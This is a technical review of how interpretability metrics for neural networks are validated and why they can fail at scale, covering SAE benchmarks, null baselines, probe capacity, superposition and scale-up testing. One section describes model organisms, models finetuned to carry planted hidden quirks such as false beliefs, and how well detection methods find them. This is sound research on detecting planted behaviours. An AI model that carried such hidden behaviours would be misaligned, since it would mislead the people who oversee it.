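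- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example to recognise a profession when all the examples of it are men. The score is the share of the bias that disappears after removing the latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession. The score is how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions.

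To measure noise, Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about

t · √2 · s ≈ 2.78 × 1.41 × s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and t is 2.78 because s comes from only five runs.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
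|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the average score. By the same standard, the 0.03 interpretability gap between handicapped and fully trained SAEs is probably more than noise, although the two studies differed in their SAEs and scoring.

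A score with little noise may still fail to distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four SAEs of clearly different designs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP fell as training continued, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents.

A harder comparison used four variants of one design, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including some versions of SCR and TPP, each seed ranked a different variant first. A researcher with one seed per variant would have chosen the best one almost at random. But the variants may have been almost equally good, in which case a valid score shouldn't separate them by much. To find out whether they were, researchers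 need to know how good each SAE really is.

### Planted features

With artificial activations, they can know this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, defined 16,384 features as directions d_i in a space of 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum of a few of them:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

The strength c_i is zero for inactive features, and b is a constant vector. On average, 34 features are active at once. Some features are active hundreds of times more often than others, and some tend to be active together. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. The SAE receives only a and has to recover the features from it.

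Two scores measure how well it succeeds. The ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. With L latents whose decoder directions are w_j, and N features, it is

GT-MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |w_j · d_i|, summed over the pairs

All directions have length 1, so each term is the size of a cosine similarity. The other score, GT-F1, compares when a latent is active with when its closest feature is active. Several latents may have the same closest feature. If TP counts the inputs on which both are active, FP those on which only the latent is, and FN those on which only the feature is, then

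F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

GT-F1 is the average over all latents.

Suppose there are three features at right angles and eight inputs. Feature A is active on inputs 1 to 4, B on 5 and 6, and C on 7 and 8. An SAE has three latents:

| Latent | Cosine with A, B, C | Active on inputs | Pair and cosine for GT-MCC | Closest feature and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1–4 | A, 1 | A, 1 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 3–6 | B, 0.6 | A, 0.5 |
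| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 5–8 | C, 1 | C, 0.67 |

GT-MCC is (1 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.87, and GT-F1 is (1 + 0.5 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.72. Latent 3 has exactly the right direction but is active twice as often as it should be, which lowers only GT-F1. Latent 2 mixes two features. GT-MCC pairs it with B because latent 1 is already paired with A, while GT-F1 counts it as a second, poor detector of A.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these activations and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A valid score should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as the ground truth.

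| Score | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combinations of common and rare features | 16 | 0.82 |
| TPP, common features | 10 | −0.03 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did well, but its accuracy for single features was above 99% for almost every SAE, which leaves little room to separate good SAEs. TPP at its standard setting was uncorrelated with GT-MCC for the common features that the SAEs should have learned. For features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, the correlation was 0.42, when a valid score should have none. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents removed, but Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

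Across three variations of the artificial data, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. With only five trained SAEs per variation, even a rank correlation of 0.90 is not significant, so this spread is weaker evidence against SCR than the result for the perfect SAE.

Tests with planted features also show that explained variance is a poor guide to how many features an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE one latent per feature. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and explained about 67% of the variance.

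The ranking of SAE designs depends on which features the researchers plant in the activations. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's activations, Matryoshka SAEs, whose training favours general concepts over specific ones, learned the best features. On Korznikov and colleagues' activations, which contain no trees of general and specific features, the same design was among the three that recovered 7 to 9% of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because it assumes that activations are sums of sparse directions. An SAE that fails when this assumption holds is very unlikely to work on a language model, but success doesn't guarantee that it will.

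Artificial activations have no text behind them, so they can't test automated interpretability. Chanin instead damaged an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B and scored it again. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents left the interpretability score at 0.790, because that score depends only on when latents are active, not on what they add to the reconstruction. The score for editing facts fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Interpretability fell to 0.694 when all the weights were random and the number of active latents was unchanged. The interpretability score can therefore detect an SAE that has learned nothing, even though it barely separates fully trained SAEs from the handicapped ones.

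### Halving and doubling the concept labels

Another way to test an explanation score is to make a correct explanation worse on purpose. Oikarinen and colleagues represented an explanation as a list of labels that say which inputs contain the concept. In one test they deleted half of the positive labels at random, making the concept too narrow, and in the other they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, making it too broad. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in each test.

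Recall is the share of the inputs activating a unit that contain the concept. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 1,000 inputs, and the concept labels mark exactly those 10. We then either delete five labels or add ten wrong ones:

| Metric | Correct labels | Half deleted | Ten wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: TP / (TP + FN) | 10/10 = 1 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 10/10 = 1 | 5/5 = 1 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
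| Intersection over union: TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 10/10 = 1 | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/20 = 0.5 |

Here TP counts the inputs that activate the unit and carry the label, FP those that only carry the label, and FN those that only activate the unit. Wrong labels add to FP, which recall doesn't include, so recall stays at 1 however many we add. Even the label "contains text" would have a recall of 1. Precision doesn't include FN, so it can't detect missing labels.

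Recall is popular because it takes little work to measure. Human raters need to look only at the inputs that activate the unit, since no others affect the score. But this means they never see inputs that fit the description without activating the unit, which would show that the description is too broad.

Of 18 metrics, Oikarinen and colleagues found only five that clearly passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The AUC failed because most units are rarely active. In the example, the ten wrong labels fall among 990 inactive inputs, so the AUC drops only from 1 to (980 + 0.5 × 10) / 990 = 0.995, although half of the labels are wrong. If the unit were active on 100 of the 1,000 inputs and we added 100 wrong labels, the AUC would drop to 0.944.

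This matters for the comparison of trained and random transformers because its interpretability scores are also AUCs. If the incorrect examples come mostly from unrelated text, a description can cover twice as many words as it should and still get almost the same score. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test that exact procedure, but they tested a common shortcut in which half of the sampled inputs are those that activate the unit most. Correlation passes both tests on ordinary samples but fails with this shortcut, because the sample then resembles the one used for recall.

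Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. On units whose concept the researchers knew, such as the output units of image classifiers, correlation was best at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones.

### Choosing the null network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a hypothesis test that compares the trained model with many random networks. The experiment on Pythia compared scores but did not include this test. With a single random network, the smallest possible p-value in the test is 1/2, even if the trained model scores far higher.

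The test can overturn results that look strong. In one of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. At every layer, they did much better than chance but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT.

What a rejection means depends on what the null keeps:

| Null | What it keeps | What a score above it supports |
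|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The activations contain information about the labels |
| All weights random | The architecture | Training added something, somewhere in the network |
| Random layers, learned embeddings | The architecture and token vectors | The trained layers added something to the token vectors |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early | Later training added something |
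| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on individual units |
| SAE with a random decoder or encoder | The trained network | Learning that part of the SAE improved the score |

In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M. The learned token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Because the null kept the learned token vectors, this is evidence that the trained layers contribute to the representation of space. If the null had randomized the token vectors too, the trained model could have beaten it just because its token vectors already contained geographic information.

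A null can also be too easy to beat. All the randomized Pythia models beat the noise control, so beating it shows only that a model's latents are related to the text. Weights from before training raise a different problem because they can be much smaller or larger than trained ones. In larger models, the step-0 version differed more from the trained model than the re-randomized versions did, especially in the size of the SAE's activations. A score that depends on size could separate step 0 from the trained model by size alone, which is a good reason to match the mean and variance of the learned weights.

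A linear probe can undo a rotation of the activations, so it scores the same on a rotated null as on the original activations. Rotation is a useful null only for claims about particular neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

The most suitable null for testing whether an SAE has found abstract concepts in a language model's layers is a network that keeps the learned embeddings and randomizes the other weights with matched mean and variance. Single-word latents can raise the average interpretability score, so a better statistic would be the share of latents with both high entropy and an accurate description, with both thresholds fixed in advance. The researcher would have to train a new SAE on each random network. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor per SAE, so at that rate 20 random networks would take ten days for a single layer.

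## Why a score that works on a small network can fail on a large one

Researchers tested the six metrics and explanations described so far on networks of very different sizes.

| Claim | Main checks | Largest network tested | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRUs keep a running total in nested arithmetic | A rival variable and longer expressions, but no ablation or untrained network | 15 hidden units | The best network roughly follows the cumulative strategy |
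| Two LSTM units carry grammatical number | Ablation of every unit, random groups of units, 20 Italian networks | 1,300 units | The storage mechanism recurs in 19 of 20 networks, but not always in two units |
| Recurrent networks from different seeds share a solution | Thousands of networks, untrained networks, a penalty that forces other solutions | Mostly 128 units | Ordinary training gives similar dynamics, but not similar weights |
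| A tiny recurrent network can be fully explained | Exact answers, calculation from the weights | 432 parameters | A full explanation at 10 parameters, and 5 of 16 units at 432 |
| PHi loss and MTD measure computation | Memorised and random text, known description length, next-token loss | 7 billion parameters | A moderate link with complexity in small transformers and a weak one with difficulty in language models |
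| High SAE scores show that a model has learned concepts | Random transformers, partly random SAEs, planted features | 6.9 billion parameters | Descriptions fit the latents, but the average score is no evidence of learning |

Only the last two claims were tested on large language models, and the evidence for both became weaker or harder to interpret. The gap between trained and random transformers shrank as the models got larger, and the correlation between scores and correct answers had opposite signs in Llama and MiMo. Ablation has a similar problem, because models of different sizes self-repair to different degrees.

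A score can fail on a large network because of several things that tend to change as networks grow, not because of the number of parameters itself. Each of these changes can cause a separate failure.

### More dimensions for a probe to use

A linear probe with two classes looks for a flat boundary with one class on each side. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of the possible labellings of a set of points such a boundary can produce. For p points in N dimensions, the number is

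C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

The formula assumes that the boundary passes through the origin and that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. A probe with a constant term counts as having one more dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that was possible for the old points remains possible, with at least one label for the new point. If the boundary can also pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift to either side gives that point either label, so the old labelling counts twice. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) labellings:

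C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

For three points in a plane, this gives 6 of the 8 possible labellings. For 1,000 points, the share rises from almost nothing to almost everything within about 100 dimensions:

| Dimensions | Share of labellings of 1,000 points that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 128 | about 10⁻¹³⁷ |
| 450 | about 0.08% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 550 | about 99.92% |
| 1,000 or more, for example 4,096 | 100% |

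If a probe perfectly separates 1,000 activations by label in a network with 128 units, the labels are almost certainly related to the activations, because the probe could fit almost no random labelling perfectly. In a language model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the same result is not evidence of a relationship, because the probe could have fitted any labels.

This applies only to the examples used to fit the probe. On new examples, a probe fitted to random, balanced labels is right about half the time at any width, so accuracy on new data is still informative. Using more examples also helps. A probe can perfectly fit half of all labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which is 256 points for 128 dimensions and 8,192 for 4,096. With 12,288 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a perfect fit to random labels is practically impossible, although the probe could still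 match most of the labels.

Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that the assumption usually fails when data are concentrated on low-dimensional structures. They divide such data into components and prove that the capacity is twice the number of dimensions spanned by the component that spans the fewest. If that component spans only 50 dimensions, the capacity is 100 points, however wide the layer is. Researchers therefore can't tell from a layer's width how easily a probe can fit arbitrary labels, but they can test this by fitting the same probe to shuffled labels.

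### Features that share dimensions

A small network trained on one task may have enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction, at right angles to the rest. Larger models are thought to use superposition, which means that they represent more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. If the activation a is a sum of features with directions d_j and strengths c_j, then reading feature 1 along its own direction gives

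d_1 · a = c_1 + Σ c_j (d_1 · d_j), summed over the other active features

With directions at right angles, the sum is zero. Now suppose the network has 768 dimensions and 34 other active features, all with random directions and a strength of 1. Each cosine is typically about 0.036 in size, and the sum about 0.21. If we count feature 1 as present whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, we get a false alarm on about 0.9% of the inputs that lack the feature. If the feature is present on only 0.1% of inputs, about nine out of ten alarms are false. The same rule would make no mistakes in a small network whose feature directions don't overlap.

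Superposition affects weights too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) shows this in a trained transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Anthropic's interpretability researchers multiplied the model's matrices together to find the direct effect of each token, position or feature on each feature or output, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights", roughly 100 times the number of parameters. Training can't set these weights independently, because they all pass through the same 256 dimensions.

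The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It remains in the model because other paths outweigh it. Its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token.

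The researchers call such connections interference weights. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, while removing the smallest weights instead raised it more. Large weights are not always misleading, though. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were also very helpful to the model.

Another feature was active on line breaks in code. It depended on attention to the surrounding code, and negative weights kept it from responding strongly to other kinds of blank space. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second path through attention almost exactly cancelled these inputs. A metric that included only the direct path would have made the feature appear to track position.

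The Transformer Circuits Thread study gives good evidence that interference occurs in trained transformers, but it used a single small model, so it can't show how interference changes with size. The most direct test, measuring how the loss changes when a weight is removed, took too much compute to run on every weight even in a model this small. According to the study, its measures are unlikely to scale easily to frontier models.

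### A few very large activations

In a recurrent network that uses the hyperbolic tangent, every unit's activation lies between -1 and 1. The residual stream of a transformer has no such limit. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, so the larger model doesn't always have the larger values. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models without such activations needed hundreds of directions.

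Large values can also make unrelated vectors look similar. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 have a cosine similarity near 0. If both also have the value 100 in the same position, the similarity rises to about

100² / (100² + 4,096) = 0.71

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found such "rogue dimensions" in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In layers 2 to 11 of both models, pairs of tokens at the start of a text had an average similarity above 0.99. Pairs elsewhere averaged 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

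Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one oversized token is enough to make a whole text look compressed. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest single direction then accounts for at least this share of the total:

M / (M + R)

If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, the share is at least 99.9%, whatever the text. The researchers found jumps of this size in the middle layers of several models. They also measured the entropy of the activations, which reflects how many directions the activations use. When they removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. A low entropy in these layers may be unrelated to how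 the model represents the rest of the text. Recalculating the score without the first token is a way to check this that takes little compute.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) shows how this kind of geometry can invalidate a metric. It compares four scores meant to measure how far a model shares its representations between languages. One of them, λ, keeps only the directions that explain 98% of the variance and counts how many tokens look more typical of another language than of their own. Another, interlingual local overlap (ILO), is based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full space. The researchers also trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages to get a transfer score.

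| Model | Directions kept | λ | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

λ rises together with transfer in these two BLOOM models, so a test on them alone would have made it look valid. But in BLOOM-7.1B it is calculated from only two directions. Probes in the high-λ layers could not identify the language from the kept directions but identified it from the discarded ones with 96 to 99% accuracy, so λ was high because the method had discarded the directions that separate the languages. λ also gives XGLM the same score as a mostly English model, although XGLM transfers much better.

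Across 21 models, the correlation with transfer was 0.90 for ILO, 0.52 for λ and 0.14 for CKA, a similarity measure also used to compare recurrent networks. Only the ILO correlation held up when the researchers compared models within the same family. They still don't call ILO a validated measure of sharing, because the models come from only five families and ILO resembles transfer in form. They recommend reporting two diagnostics with any such score: the number of directions that explain 98% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between random activations.

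### Carrying the past or rereading it

A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need from the past into a state of fixed size. A state of 650 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most 10,400 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so this state could store at most 666 such tokens. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrary texts of a given length only if the size of its state grows in proportion to that length. A small transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its own size.

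A transformer keeps vectors for all the earlier tokens and can reread them through attention, whereas a recurrent network has only its current state. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) also describes this contrast. As a result, the same memory score means different things in the two architectures. A recurrent network has lost an earlier input if nothing about it remains in the state, but a transformer with nothing about that input in its residual stream at the current token may just not have retrieved it yet. The transformer could therefore have a low memory capacity at that token and still recall the input perfectly a few tokens later.

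Ablation also has different effects in recurrent networks and transformers. Overwriting the whole state of a recurrent network erases its memory, but overwriting one position in a transformer leaves the other positions available. To test a claim about memory in a transformer, researchers also have to block access to the earlier tokens.

Some recent language models combine attention and recurrence, so the two can be compared directly. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes one such comparison. After the model reads a context, the researchers keep either the stored vectors that attention uses or the recurrent state, reset the other, and let the model continue with a question. They conclude that the recurrent state does not work as a memory from which the model can retrieve particular items. For this kind of recall, the recurrent part of a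 hybrid model would therefore be the wrong place to apply a memory metric, even one validated on recurrent networks.

### One task or many

A researcher can vary one quantity in a toy task and hold the rest constant, but many quantities vary together in ordinary text. A harder mathematics problem may also have a longer solution and less common notation, so a score that correlates with difficulty could be measuring any of the three. Defining the toy variable exactly doesn't help to separate them, because the rival explanations were absent from the toy task.

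A language model's components do more than one job. In the small transformer from the Transformer Circuits Thread study, individual neurons contributed to several features, and a single virtual weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others. Ablating such a component therefore measures the combined effect of everything it does.

Averages over general text can hide an important mechanism. If a model needs a mechanism for only one token in 1,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 2 nats, the average loss rises by 0.002 nats. In a network trained on one task, almost every input might depend on the mechanism. Removing the LSTM's singular-number unit had little effect on a mixed set of sentences, which is a mild version of this averaging problem. To reveal a specialised mechanism, a test on a large model needs inputs that depend on it and similar inputs that don't.

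### Test models that are unusually easy to interpret

Researchers can get some ground truth about a language model by training it to have a known, unusual behaviour, or quirk. Such models are called model organisms. A good interpretability method should find the quirk, but this deliberate training may leave clues that ordinary training would not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, made by finetuning models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on narrow data. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they added the average difference to the finetuned model's activations as it wrote, it produced text that resembled its finetuning data. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying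 the general purpose of the finetuning as one that could only chat with the models. An interpretability method could therefore do well on such models by detecting signs of recent, narrow finetuning.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the result depends on the training method. They built 61 model organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters each. The quirks were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Otherwise, an interpretability method might find the quirk more easily in some models just because the quirk was stronger there.

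One method they tested, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. The researchers then distilled these model organisms by training new models on their outputs. The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers built the quirk into the model's original post-training instead of adding it afterwards. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference in the one quirk family they tested this on, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

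The two studies disagree about the effect of mixing ordinary text into the training data. The earlier one found that it removed most of the traces. In Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Researchers therefore can't assume that a mixed training set makes a test model realistic.

Special training can also make a model harder to interpret by damaging it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 model organisms with a gentler method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then applied the logit lens, which uses the model's own output layer to translate activations into words. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models that regained the most general knowledge and chat quality. So even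 after checking that a model organism has the intended quirk, a low score may reflect a damaged model and a high score may reflect an unrealistic trace.

### Findings that do carry over

Some findings do recur in models of different sizes. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern with the help of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by Sean Trott, points to evidence that induction heads appear at similar points in training and at similar relative depths across model sizes.

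Trott tested the simpler previous-token heads in nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. If A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j, the score for a text of n tokens is

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

A score of 1 means that the head always attends to the previous token. In all four model sizes, the highest-scoring heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The layer where they emerged was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was the third or fourth, depending on the seed. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and the heads reached higher scores.

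The similar timing across 36 networks is good evidence that this pattern of attention does not depend on one seed or size. The higher peak in larger models is less convincing, because Trott took the highest score among all heads. The 14-million-parameter model has 24 heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 384, so the maximum would tend to be higher in the larger model even if its heads were no more specialised. Trott acknowledges in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the study measured only where the heads attend. It didn't remove them to find out what they do for the model.

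These heads avoid several of the problems above. Their definition uses token positions, which researchers know exactly in any text, so it needs no human labels. The score is a share of attention and doesn't depend on the width of the model. The function also helps predict text in general, so training favors it in models of all sizes. A score for "truth" or "difficulty" has none of these advantages. Trott suggests looking for other mechanisms that, like these heads, are closely tied to the training objective.

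### Tests between toy and frontier scale

Going directly from a toy network to a frontier model changes everything at once, so a failure can't be traced to its cause. A better approach is to change one factor at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the toy network | Task and architecture | Probes that can fit anything |
| Recurrent network to transformer | Task and accuracy | A different kind of memory |
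| One task to several | Architecture and size | Shared components and overlapping features |
| Artificial to natural text, with a known property planted | Architecture and size | Rival variables in ordinary text |
| Model size within one family | Training data and method | A shrinking gap to the null baseline |
| Model family | Approximate size | Large activations and other peculiarities of one family |

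Before testing a larger model, researchers should write down the formula, the rule for choosing a layer, the tokens they will leave out, the result they expect and what would count as failure. A rule such as "the layer halfway through the model" can apply to every size, whereas "the layer with the clearest result" guarantees some success. Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible, and a prediction made after seeing the scores is neither. For a memory score, the prediction might be that it falls to the null baseline when the model loses access to the relevant tokens, but not when it loses access to the same number of other tokens.

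It helps to train several networks at each step while this is still practical. The Pythia models are useful for testing the effect of size because several sizes share the same training data and have multiple seeds. Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. Holmström and colleagues point out that architecture, training data and size all vary together among their 21 models.

**Recompute the null baseline at every size.** A baseline from a small network doesn't carry over, because chance results change with the number of dimensions, heads and latents. Probes need shuffled labels, similarity scores need random pairs of activations, and a maximum over heads needs a comparison that allows for the number of heads. The following invented scores show why this matters:

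| Model size | Trained model | Random model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Large | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

The metric becomes less able to detect what training added as models get larger. The trained model's score still rises steadily, which makes the metric seem to work better.

**Plant known properties in larger models, in more than one way.** Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training method, the data and the base model, including distilled versions, and matching how often the models show the behaviour. Wang and colleagues add two checks. The behaviour should disappear when its trigger is absent, and the model should keep its general abilities. If it has lost some of them, researchers can move its weights part of the way back towards the original model:

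W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

Setting q = 1 changes nothing, while setting q = 0 removes the planted behaviour. Intermediate values may keep the behaviour and repair some of the damage. A metric should also be run on the original model, where its score for the planted property should be low.

A paper should report results for every model size and family tested, including those where the score fails, along with the null baselines and the two diagnostics for dominant directions. If the score separates planted from unplanted models up to 1 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, researchers can next look for the cause between those sizes. If the paper reports only the sizes where the score works, others may use it at sizes where it has already failed.
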